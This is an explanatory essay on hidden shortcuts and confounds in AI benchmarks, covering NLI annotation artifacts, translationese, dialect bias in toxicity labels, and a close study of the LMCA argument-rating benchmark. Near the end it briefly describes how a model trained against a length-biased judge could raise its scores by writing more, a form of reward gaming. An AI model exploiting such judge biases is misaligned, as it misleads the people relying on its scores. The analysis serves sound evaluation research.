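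Without the premise, a program should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Two groups tested this in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*).

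| Test set | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as the training data | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The cues came from shortcuts workers took when writing hypotheses. They could easily contradict a caption by denying it or saying that the person in it was asleep. Poliak and colleagues found "Nobody" only in contradictions, along with 88% of the uses of "sleeping". To write a neutral hypothesis, workers often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. For entailments, workers often replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors".

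The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included an example in which two dogs run through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral hypothesis added the purpose "to catch a stick".

The flaw is in the dataset as a whole, where a word such as "nobody" should appear under all three labels but appears mostly under one. This doesn't make any single label wrong. "Nobody is running" does contradict a caption about runners, so more raters would confirm the label and agreement would be high.

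A partial-input baseline can also succeed for legitimate reasons. In one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the task is to judge whether someone or something in a sentence was, for instance, sentient. Their program scored 86.6% without the premise, more than the best published result with it (80.6%), partly because it could use word meanings, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Knowing what words mean is part of understanding language, although it isn't inference from a premise. In another dataset, many of the false hypotheses were ungrammatical, and relying on that clue is much harder to defend. On four of the ten datasets, the program did no better than guessing the most common label.

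### Whether a model uses the shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items their classifier got right and items it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. The drop suggests this, but the second group may also contain more items that are difficult or wrongly labelled.

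Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting the premises of 300 SNLI items to change the correct label. They chose items that a program with limited information had labelled correctly. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, which made the pair a contradiction. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which made it an entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label and be wrong nearly every time.

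A RoBERTa language model trained on SNLI classified about 73% of the edited items correctly. It had learned to use the premise, even though cues in its training data let it score 70% without one. But it classified only 42% of the items that changed from neutral to entailment correctly, so it still relied partly on those cues.

Other models do depend on a shortcut. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark in which a judge model reads an AI agent's log to find the step that caused a failure. The benchmark's creators had inserted the errors, so the labels came from the insertion and not from raters. In 310 of 311 logs from one agent, the insertion also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without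 moving the error.

| Judge model | Accuracy on original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 58.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no special training | 57.2% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 31–36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark's labels | 99.7–100% | 98–99 |

All four judges could have used the shortcut, but only the two trained on the labels relied heavily on it. A strong partial-input baseline proves that a shortcut exists, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires testing that model with the cue moved or removed.

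### Why a weak baseline does not clear a dataset

A cue may be visible only when both parts of an item are present. To demonstrate this, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. For example, when the premise had A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. With other premise code words, B, D and F meant different labels, so neither code word revealed the label by itself. A program could label every item correctly from the two code words without understanding either sentence, but no baseline limited to one sentence would detect the pattern.

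They found a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the items it had missed. For example, when the noun was "camera", a hypothesis that a boy was crying was probably a contradiction, because people looking at a camera in the training data were usually smiling.

The program must also be able to find the cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21–29% when models see only the hypothesis and 77–88% when they see both sentences. Because random guessing would give 33.3%, *SEA-NLI* concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The test used general-purpose chat models, which may answer "neutral" to almost everything when there is no premise. Always answering "neutral" gives about 17% if the three labels are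 equally common and F1 is averaged over them. A classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, like the 2018 classifiers, would be a stricter test.

### Newer datasets and the length-only baseline

Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 82% and 88% on inference items written by GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4 seems to use the same giveaway words as people do, and more consistently.

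The simplest partial-input baseline uses only the word count. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that this baseline had an AUC of 0.710 on MedHallu, a set of correct and false answers to medical questions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In HaluEval QA, a general question set, false answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem.

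Length isn't always this informative. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses human preference data in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer, and length alone could not reliably identify them. In JUDGMENTBENCH, by contrast, the intended order of Yang and colleagues' answers almost matches their order by length, so anyone who tests a judge model against it should also report the length-only score.

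Namjoo and colleagues also checked 14 benchmarks with six simple features, including length, negation and hedging. On TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions, the features separated true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without using the question. Removing the count of negative words lowered this to 62.5%. Some of that signal is legitimate, since the right response to a misconception is often "No".

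To repair TruthfulQA, the researchers repeatedly removed the pair that most strengthened the pattern and refitted the classifier. They kept 476 of 790 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2% using the six features. They then trained nine other classifiers to recognise true statements, once on the full set and once on the pruned set. They tested these on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were the longer, hedged and negative ones. Pruning significantly improved five of the nine on this test. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing. On questions written without regard to the cues, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

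Pruning can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make "no" a sign that an item is not a contradiction. Namjoo and colleagues' refitting guards against this only for their six features.

Sometimes the cue comes from a labelling convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked at failures on τ-bench, which includes airline customer-service tasks. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive faulty step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the labelled step was usually where the agent gave up, so a rule that picked the last step was nearly always right. On the confirmed failures, the best rule based on position did little better than chance.

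### Translated source text

The origin of a text can distort a benchmark even if every rater scores accurately. Until 2018, the WMT machine translation conference saved money by using the same news sentences in both translation directions. About half of the 2,001 sentences in its 2017 Chinese–English test set came from Chinese news. The rest came from English news that a person had translated into Chinese, and the systems had to translate them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more standardised than original writing, so it may be easier for a machine to translate.

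Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, regrouped the human ratings from 2016 to 2018 by the original language of each text. The table shows the score, out of 100, of the best system on each part for some of the 2017 language pairs.

| Direction | All sentences | Original source text | Translated source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 82.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
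| Chinese to English | 73.2 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| English to German | 72.9 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
| English to Turkish | 53.4 | 40.0 | 65.2 |

Scores were higher on translated source text in all 17 translation directions, although the gap for Russian to English almost vanished in 2018. Raters compared each output with a human reference, and when the source was a translation, the reference was original writing. The higher scores could therefore have come from either the translated source or the original reference.

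Evidence that the rankings changed is weaker. For German to English in 2017, the ranking on original text had a Kendall correlation of only 0.345 with the official ranking. The correlation was 0.939 when Zhang and Toral treated systems as tied if WMT could not separate them statistically. Most of the changes in rank were therefore among these tied systems, and using any random half of the ratings would also have reordered some of them.

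The comparison with human translators was more sensitive. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system had matched human quality on the 2017 Chinese–English test. Toral and colleagues then separated sentences originally written in Chinese from those translated into Chinese, as Zhang and Toral recount. Human translators did better than the system on the original sentences, but there was no significant difference on the translated ones. Mixing the two had made the system look closer to human quality than it was on news originally written in Chinese. From 2019, WMT built most of its news test sets only from text originally written in the source language.

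### Dialect in toxicity labels

Rewriting a text in another dialect can show whether its score depends on dialect. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" ordinarily means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a public tool trained on crowd workers' labels, rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second 6%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used this example to introduce a study of the labels themselves.

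They took two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, and estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger (0.35). Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

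Such correlations do not show that the raters were at fault. The smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech list, which could have produced an unrepresentative sample of each dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Separate groups of crowd workers saw the tweets with no extra information, with the likely dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group labelled each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

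| Extra information | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". The words were the same in every condition, so the labels must depend partly on what raters assume about the author. Measuring agreement would not have revealed this, since kappa for "offensive to anyone" was a reasonable 0.48.

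The experiment does not establish which labels are right. Raters who are told a tweet's dialect may understand it better, or they may hold back from labelling it offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About 75% of the raters described themselves as white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that this kind of prompt can sometimes strengthen raters' biases instead of reducing them.

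Labels also vary with raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up study, measured these beliefs with questionnaires. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. An average over many raters would therefore depend on who was in the pool.

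Several later projects tried to repair the classifiers or the labels without hiring new raters. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) trained classifiers to detect abuse while suppressing signs of dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tried to correct tweets' labels by using GPT-3 to rewrite the tweets in white-aligned English. This works only if the rewrite keeps the original's meaning and tone.

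### Changing the mix of cases

A cue can also go unnoticed because it usually points to the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judge models that compare two answers to a question about an image. On a benchmark of 7,756 human-labelled pairs, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%, apparently because it was choosing between the answers mostly by their text.

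Zou and colleagues suspected that judges favoured the answer with more detail. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. On a sample of 100 pairs, its decisions matched people's 91% of the time. They then divided the benchmark by whether the raters had preferred the more informative answer. The raters had rejected it in 32% of pairs, typically because it said something that the image did not support.

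| Judge model | More informative answer preferred by raters | Less informative answer preferred by raters | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 59.6% |

The last column shows the expected accuracy if both kinds of pair were equally common. When Zou and colleagues resampled the benchmark to that mix, accuracy fell to around 55%, only slightly above chance. On the original mix, a rule that always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68%, slightly above GPT-4o's score.

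Length explains part of this preference. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the two answers' lengths differed by at most five words. This shrank the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy on the two kinds of pair from 59 points to 45.

Label errors can also produce a gap, because splitting the pairs by the raters' choice puts many of the errors in the smaller group. Suppose that raters choose the wrong answer in 10% of pairs at random. To produce the observed 68/32 split, the more informative answer would have to be truly better in 72.5% of pairs. About 23% of the labels in the smaller group would then be wrong, compared with 4% in the larger one. A perfect judge would agree with 77% of the labels in the smaller group and 96% in the larger one, a gap of 19 points without any bias. Zou and colleagues treat the human labels as unbiased. Ordinary label noise is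 still unlikely to be the main explanation, because they had corrected errors by hand beforehand and GPT-4o's gap is three times as large as the 19 points in this example.

The balanced score separates judges that check the image from judges that rely on detail in the answers, which the original mix barely does. It doesn't estimate how well a judge would do in practice, where the more informative answer may well be better most of the time.

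Changing the mix of failures can also break a tie. In AFTraj, another collection of agent failures that Xu and Gao audited, GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier that read one turn at a time both found the faulty turn in 50.3% of cases. The classifier did better on errors the benchmark's creators had inserted (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on errors agents had made themselves (20.0% against 54.5%). They tied only because two-thirds of the failures were inserted; with equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4.1 would lead by 51% to 43%. But every coding failure in the test set was inserted, so regrouping by the source of the error also changes the mix of subjects, and the test set alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused the difference in accuracy.

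## A close look at one benchmark: expert ratings of philosophical arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests how well language models judge arguments about questions that no experiment or proof can settle, such as whether a lack of money makes people less free. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created it. They expect experts to disagree about the answers to such questions, but think experts can mostly agree on how good a particular argument is.

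Each item consists of a *position* and a *critique* that tries to refute it. Positions range from a single line to essays of many pages, on subjects such as ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Rating a critique takes an expert at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. A model rates the same critique and is scored on how closely its rating matches the expert's.

### Two versions with different scores

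The paper accompanying the first version of LMCA ranked about 40 models by how often they put critiques in the wrong order. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on this version is 100 times the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings.

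| | First version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |
| Main score | Ranking error (lower is better) | Correlation × 100 (higher is better) |

Emery Cooper, one of the creators, rated nearly every critique in both versions. The other five raters contributed at most 512 of the first version's ratings. In the August version, at least 782 critiques have only one rating, since there are 679 more ratings than critiques. A high LMCA score therefore mostly shows that a model can predict Cooper's ratings. If Cooper consistently undervalues some kind of argument, a model that does the same will score higher.

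LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which also includes a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The highest index score in August 2026 was 73.6, for Claude Opus 5. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

### Seven ratings for each critique

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

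| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can tell what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
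| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall rating starts from strength multiplied by centrality. This product is meant to be the fraction of a reader's belief in the position that should be lost because of the critique. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true and each enough on its own. The conclusion is then 75% likely. Disproving one reason lowers this to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only that reason has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6.

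The raters often could not tell how to divide the product between centrality and strength. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting fails an unimportant criterion, which the critique calls essential. One rater may take the target to be approval voting itself, which is central to the position but barely damaged, and give a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.2. Another may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The critique refutes that claim, but the claim hardly matters, so this rater gives a centrality of 0.2 and a strength of 0.9. The two raters differ by 0.7 on each dimension, but the product is 0.18 for both. LMCA therefore compares only the products.

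### Why a constant guess can beat a good judge

Squared error, the average of the squared differences between a model's ratings and the expert's, is a common way to score numerical predictions. On the first version of LMCA, only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average overall rating of a little over 0.3.

Many of the models could still tell good critiques from bad ones. Squared error also depends on scale use. If the model's and the expert's ratings have the same standard deviation σ, their correlation is r, and the model's average is d too high, then

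mean squared error = d² + 2σ²(1 − r)

The constant guess has an error of σ², so the model wins only if

r > 0.5 + d² / (2σ²)

If σ is 0.3, a model with the right average rating needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the baseline, and one whose ratings average 0.2 too high needs a correlation above 0.72. A model whose ratings average 0.3 too high cannot beat the baseline even if it orders the critiques perfectly.

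Squared error also rewards caution. If the expert gave only zeros and ones, a model that did the same and was right 80% of the time would have an error of 0.20. It could lower this to 0.16 by giving 0.2 and 0.8 instead, without understanding the arguments any better.

The first version's main score, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, avoids both problems. It measures whether the model ranks two critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. The error is zero for the right order, the difference between the expert's two ratings for the wrong order, and half that difference for a tie. If the expert rates two critiques 0.50 and 0.10, the error is 0.40 for the wrong order and 0.20 for a tie.

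| Model's ratings | Mean squared error | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.051 | 0.40 |

The generous model in the second row has the largest squared error, although it is the only one that ranks the better critique higher. Weighting by the difference between the expert's ratings also limits the effect of noisy labels. If the expert had given 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for the wrong order would be only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert might reverse such a close pair on another day.

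The first version had 856 usable pairs from 255 positions. Random guessing had an average loss of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model tested, had an average loss of 0.080. Random guessing should lose half the average difference between paired critiques, so that difference was about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore lost about 23% of what it would have lost by getting every pair wrong.

A ranking error cannot show whether a model's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9, which matters to someone who wants to know whether a critique is strong in absolute terms. The creators therefore also used a combined loss:

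loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × product + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the expert's, and "product" is strength times centrality. If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity terms, weighted equally, because the other ratings mean little when a critique is unintelligible.

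The two measures can rank models very differently.

| Model | Weighted ranking error | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ranked the critiques no better than chance, yet its combined loss was about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked them much better. This is probably because the two models used the rating scale differently, although the combined loss also covers dimensions that the ranking error leaves out.

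Like the ranking error, the correlation in the August 2026 version is unaffected by a model's overall severity and spread. But it compares critiques of different positions, so a model could score above zero from knowledge of the positions alone. For example, if critiques of one-line positions tended to be strong and critiques of long essays weak, a model could get a positive correlation without distinguishing between critiques of the same position. This would not improve its ranking error. However, the correlation can include positions with only one critique, which the ranking error has to leave out.

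### Agreement before discussion

Three other experts each rated more than 100 critiques that Cooper had also rated. The table compares their ratings and GPT-5's with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques, using the combined loss.

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
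| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three people's ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. This is the best evidence in the first version that the experts agreed on something the model missed, because Cooper had not seen the others' ratings when first rating the arguments. But the raters had all worked on the same project, so they may share views that other philosophers would reject.

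The creators also had a larger panel rate a validation set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, while Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. They gave their first ratings without seeing each other's. They then discussed the critiques and revised their ratings, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and more time in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

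The next table gives the combined loss against the average of the panel's final ratings. The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the 23 shared critiques, the furthest rater's first ratings were almost as far from the final average as GPT-5's ratings. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.073 for the raters and 0.036 for GPT-5. On all 52 critiques, the weighted ranking error was between 0.007 and 0.024 for the raters' first ratings, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5, but GPT-5's margin of error was 0.07. The benchmark's creators advise caution about that comparison.

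### Whether agreement after discussion is independent evidence

The close agreement among the final ratings does not show that they are correct, because the raters had heard each other's reasons and reached the final average together. A persuasive rater could have moved the whole panel towards a mistake, and the final ratings would still agree just as closely.

The calculation also favours the raters because each person's own rating is part of the average. Suppose four raters and a model all have independent errors of the same size. The variance of the gap between one rater and the panel's average is 3/4 of the error variance, but for the model it is 5/4. The model's typical gap would therefore be 29% larger even though the model was just as accurate. GPT-5's loss was about two and a half times the raters' final losses, so this explains only a small part of the difference.

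The discussion helps explain the initial disagreements. Raters had read a position or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. Large differences on correctness often came from raters misjudging by eye how much of a critique was true, and these were easy to settle. On one critique, raters who held opposite views about its conclusion still came to agree closely on its strength. This is only weak evidence for the idea behind LMCA, because it comes from a single critique.

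Cooper also double-checked most of the 52 ratings before the discussion and before seeing anyone else's. This lowered Cooper's loss against the later average from 0.123 to 0.077, so much of the improvement came from double-checking, without any pressure from the group. Cooper could consult the best judge models' ratings while checking, but thought they helped little compared with the double-checking itself.

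Elsewhere in the dataset, critiques were occasionally rated again because the first rating differed greatly from a judge model's. This can correct mistakes, but not those that the expert and the model share. Suppose an expert makes ten mistakes and a model makes four of the same ones. Rechecking only the disagreements can correct the other six, leaving only the mistakes that the model shares. The corrected labels are better, but they make that model look more accurate than it is. The dataset keeps the earlier ratings, so users can measure how much the revisions helped each model.

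### The disagreements that remained

After the discussion, the panel had reduced most of its large disagreements to at most 0.3 between any two raters. That is still large on this scale, nearly as large as the average difference between the two critiques in a pair in the first version.

Three disagreements stayed larger. In one, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another concerned a critique of the position that poverty restricts what people can do with their freedom but not the freedom itself, since only other people's actions can make someone unfree. According to the critique, a person born without legs is in the same state as a person whose government removes their legs at birth, so both should count as equally unfree. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, while the others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

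How good the critique is depends on whether the comparison seems convincing, and further argument did not settle that. If Oesterheld's ratings are scored against Cooper's, the differences are 0.43 for overall, 0.53 for the product, 0.14 for clarity and 0.61 for correctness, which gives

0.5 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.40

That is nearly three times Oesterheld's average loss. For most of the dataset, Cooper's rating is the only one. If that were true of this critique, a model whose ratings matched those of the three other experts would have about the same loss on it.

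The third disagreement was over a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its four overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the position already accounted for this objection. LMCA's rubric gives little credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already know, but this position does not mention the right to choose.

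The creators suggest that longer positions that include more background would prevent some of these disputes. They also found strength ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to justify than those near the ends of the scale. When two ratings in that range differed by less than 0.3, sometimes neither rater could give a reason for the difference.

### The ceiling of 85

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the experts' agreement that the best possible model would score about 85. Under the simple noise model, the ceiling is the square root of the labels' reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85²). A model that scores 68 would have an estimated correlation of 0.68 / 0.85, or 0.80, with what the experts' ratings have in common.

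The estimate is approximate, partly because the validation set is small. If a correlation of 0.72 came from two raters and 52 critiques, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.83, and the ceiling from 75 to 91. The extra raters, and the critiques elsewhere in the dataset that two people rated, narrow this range. A single ceiling for the whole dataset is also approximate because some critiques have more ratings than others. If one rating has a reliability of 0.72, the average of two has a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 91.

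Discussion between raters could raise the figure, because ratings that people revised together agree more closely than independent ones. A ceiling estimated from those ratings would be too high for the many critiques that one person rated alone.

The ceiling calculation also counts everything the experts share as quality. If 0.10 of the 0.72 came from a shared taste for one style of argument, a perfect judge of quality would score about 79 (the square root of 0.62), while a model that favoured the same style could reach 85. A model could even pass 85 on the critiques that only Cooper rated, by learning preferences that only Cooper has. A score above the ceiling would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model had learned such preferences, not proof that it had surpassed the experts.

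### Length and source as confounds

The critiques come from both language models and people. The creators acknowledge that the model-written critiques are mostly weak and that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong. They warn that a model may be able to score highly in "meaningless ways". It could give low ratings to prose it recognises as a language model's and high ratings to long critiques by people, without following the arguments.

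As a rough example, suppose half the critiques are model-written with an average rating of 0.15, the other half are human-written with an average of 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 0.3. A program that predicted ratings using only whether a model or a human wrote each critique would have a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings and an LMCA score of 50. The real averages may be closer together, but anyone with the source and rating of each critique could calculate the real correlation.

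The rubric itself gives longer critiques some advantage. An extra argument should never lower the product of strength and centrality, and a critique that is 90% wrong but contains one correct argument should generally get the same product as that argument alone. If each argument has an independent 10% chance of refuting the position, a critique with five arguments has a 41% chance of refuting it. Wordiness alone does not count as dead weight either.

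Other parts of the rubric tend to lower the ratings of longer critiques. Wrong arguments reduce the correctness rating, and a second objection reduces the "single issue" rating. A critique that contains a perfect refutation but is otherwise rambling and full of errors may get an overall rating of only 0.5. It is therefore hard to predict from the rubric how strongly length should correlate with the overall rating.

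Experts' guesses about whether a person or a model wrote a critique may also have influenced their ratings. The creators describe model-written critiques in which a correct point seemed accidental and the next sentence showed no understanding of it. Raters disagreed about how much credit such points deserved. A rater who suspects that a model wrote a critique may be less willing to read a vague sentence charitably, which would lower the rating for a reason other than the argument itself. One way to test for this would be to have people rewrite some of the model-written critiques in their own words before new experts rate them.

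The benchmark's creators are somewhat reassured that newer and larger models generally did better, as they do on other benchmarks. But more capable models are probably also better at recognising model-written prose, so the same ranking could appear even if the models were judging whether a person or a model wrote each argument instead of its quality.

The confounds would do more harm if a judge model were used to train other models. Cooper and colleagues already use one model to write new critiques and another to rate them. They show the rating model the rubric and three rated examples, and they report that its ratings are fairly accurate. If such a judge scored critiques higher for being longer, a model in training could raise its scores by writing more.

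### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* offers the most direct evidence so far on whether a model's success on LMCA depends on the wording of the critiques. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, on the experts' ratings. They asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, without letting it reason at length first, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. If it put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, for example, its rating was 7.4. Training moved the probability towards the expert's rating, with partial credit for nearby digits.

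They split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. The trained model had a lower weighted ranking error than the original on all five test sets, and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one test set, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training lowered it to 0.053.

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. The next table covers the critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

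| Source of the weak critiques | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or above | Trained model rated 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model was far too generous to both groups, but especially to critiques by other models. The percentages correspond to about 17 of 58 critiques and 4 of 42, a difference of roughly 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 35). Fluent or confident prose may have misled the model. But the creators had used judge models to filter the model-written critiques before adding them to LMCA, so the weak ones that remained were more likely to be ones that judge models overrate. The researchers think this selection was fairly weak.

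The fall to 0% in both groups doesn't show that the trained model understood the arguments, because a model that had only learned to subtract 0.3 from every rating would also never give 0.9 or above. But that subtraction wouldn't improve the ranking error, which depends only on the order of the critiques. The lower ranking error is therefore better evidence that training taught the model something besides giving lower ratings.

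To check whether the improvement came from style, the researchers tested the model on rewritten versions of the critiques. The improvement persisted, and the ratings stayed very close to those of the originals, so memorised phrases and word choices from the training set cannot explain it.

Results for Mandarin translations were mixed. The trained model did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. For one of the five divisions, they trained for 12 passes through the data instead of three, and the error on Mandarin critiques fell from 0.084 to 0.055. The original model's error was 0.098. They did not repeat the longer training on the other four divisions.

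A cue that survives rewriting could still explain the gains. A paraphrase usually has about as many arguments as the original, in the same order and at a similar length. It also keeps any objection that is generic enough for a reader to guess that a model thought of it. Translation into Mandarin preserves most of these features too, so even a completely successful translation test would not have ruled them out as the cause.

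The original model's ratings also barely changed under rewriting, yet it gave 29% of the worthless model-written critiques a rating of 0.9 or above. A model's ratings can therefore be stable under rewriting and still be seriously wrong about which critiques are good. The exact wording probably did not cause that error.

The training and test ratings also came largely from Cooper, so the model may have improved partly by learning Cooper's preferences. Comparing the trained model's ratings with Oesterheld's, Nguyen's and Kastner's first ratings would show how much of the improvement carries over to other experts.

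LMCA's creators do not appear to have published a partial-input baseline that predicts the ratings from length alone or source alone, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does not appear to report one. The trained judge's ranking error on pairs of critiques from the same source would also be informative, because knowing the source does not help to order such a pair.
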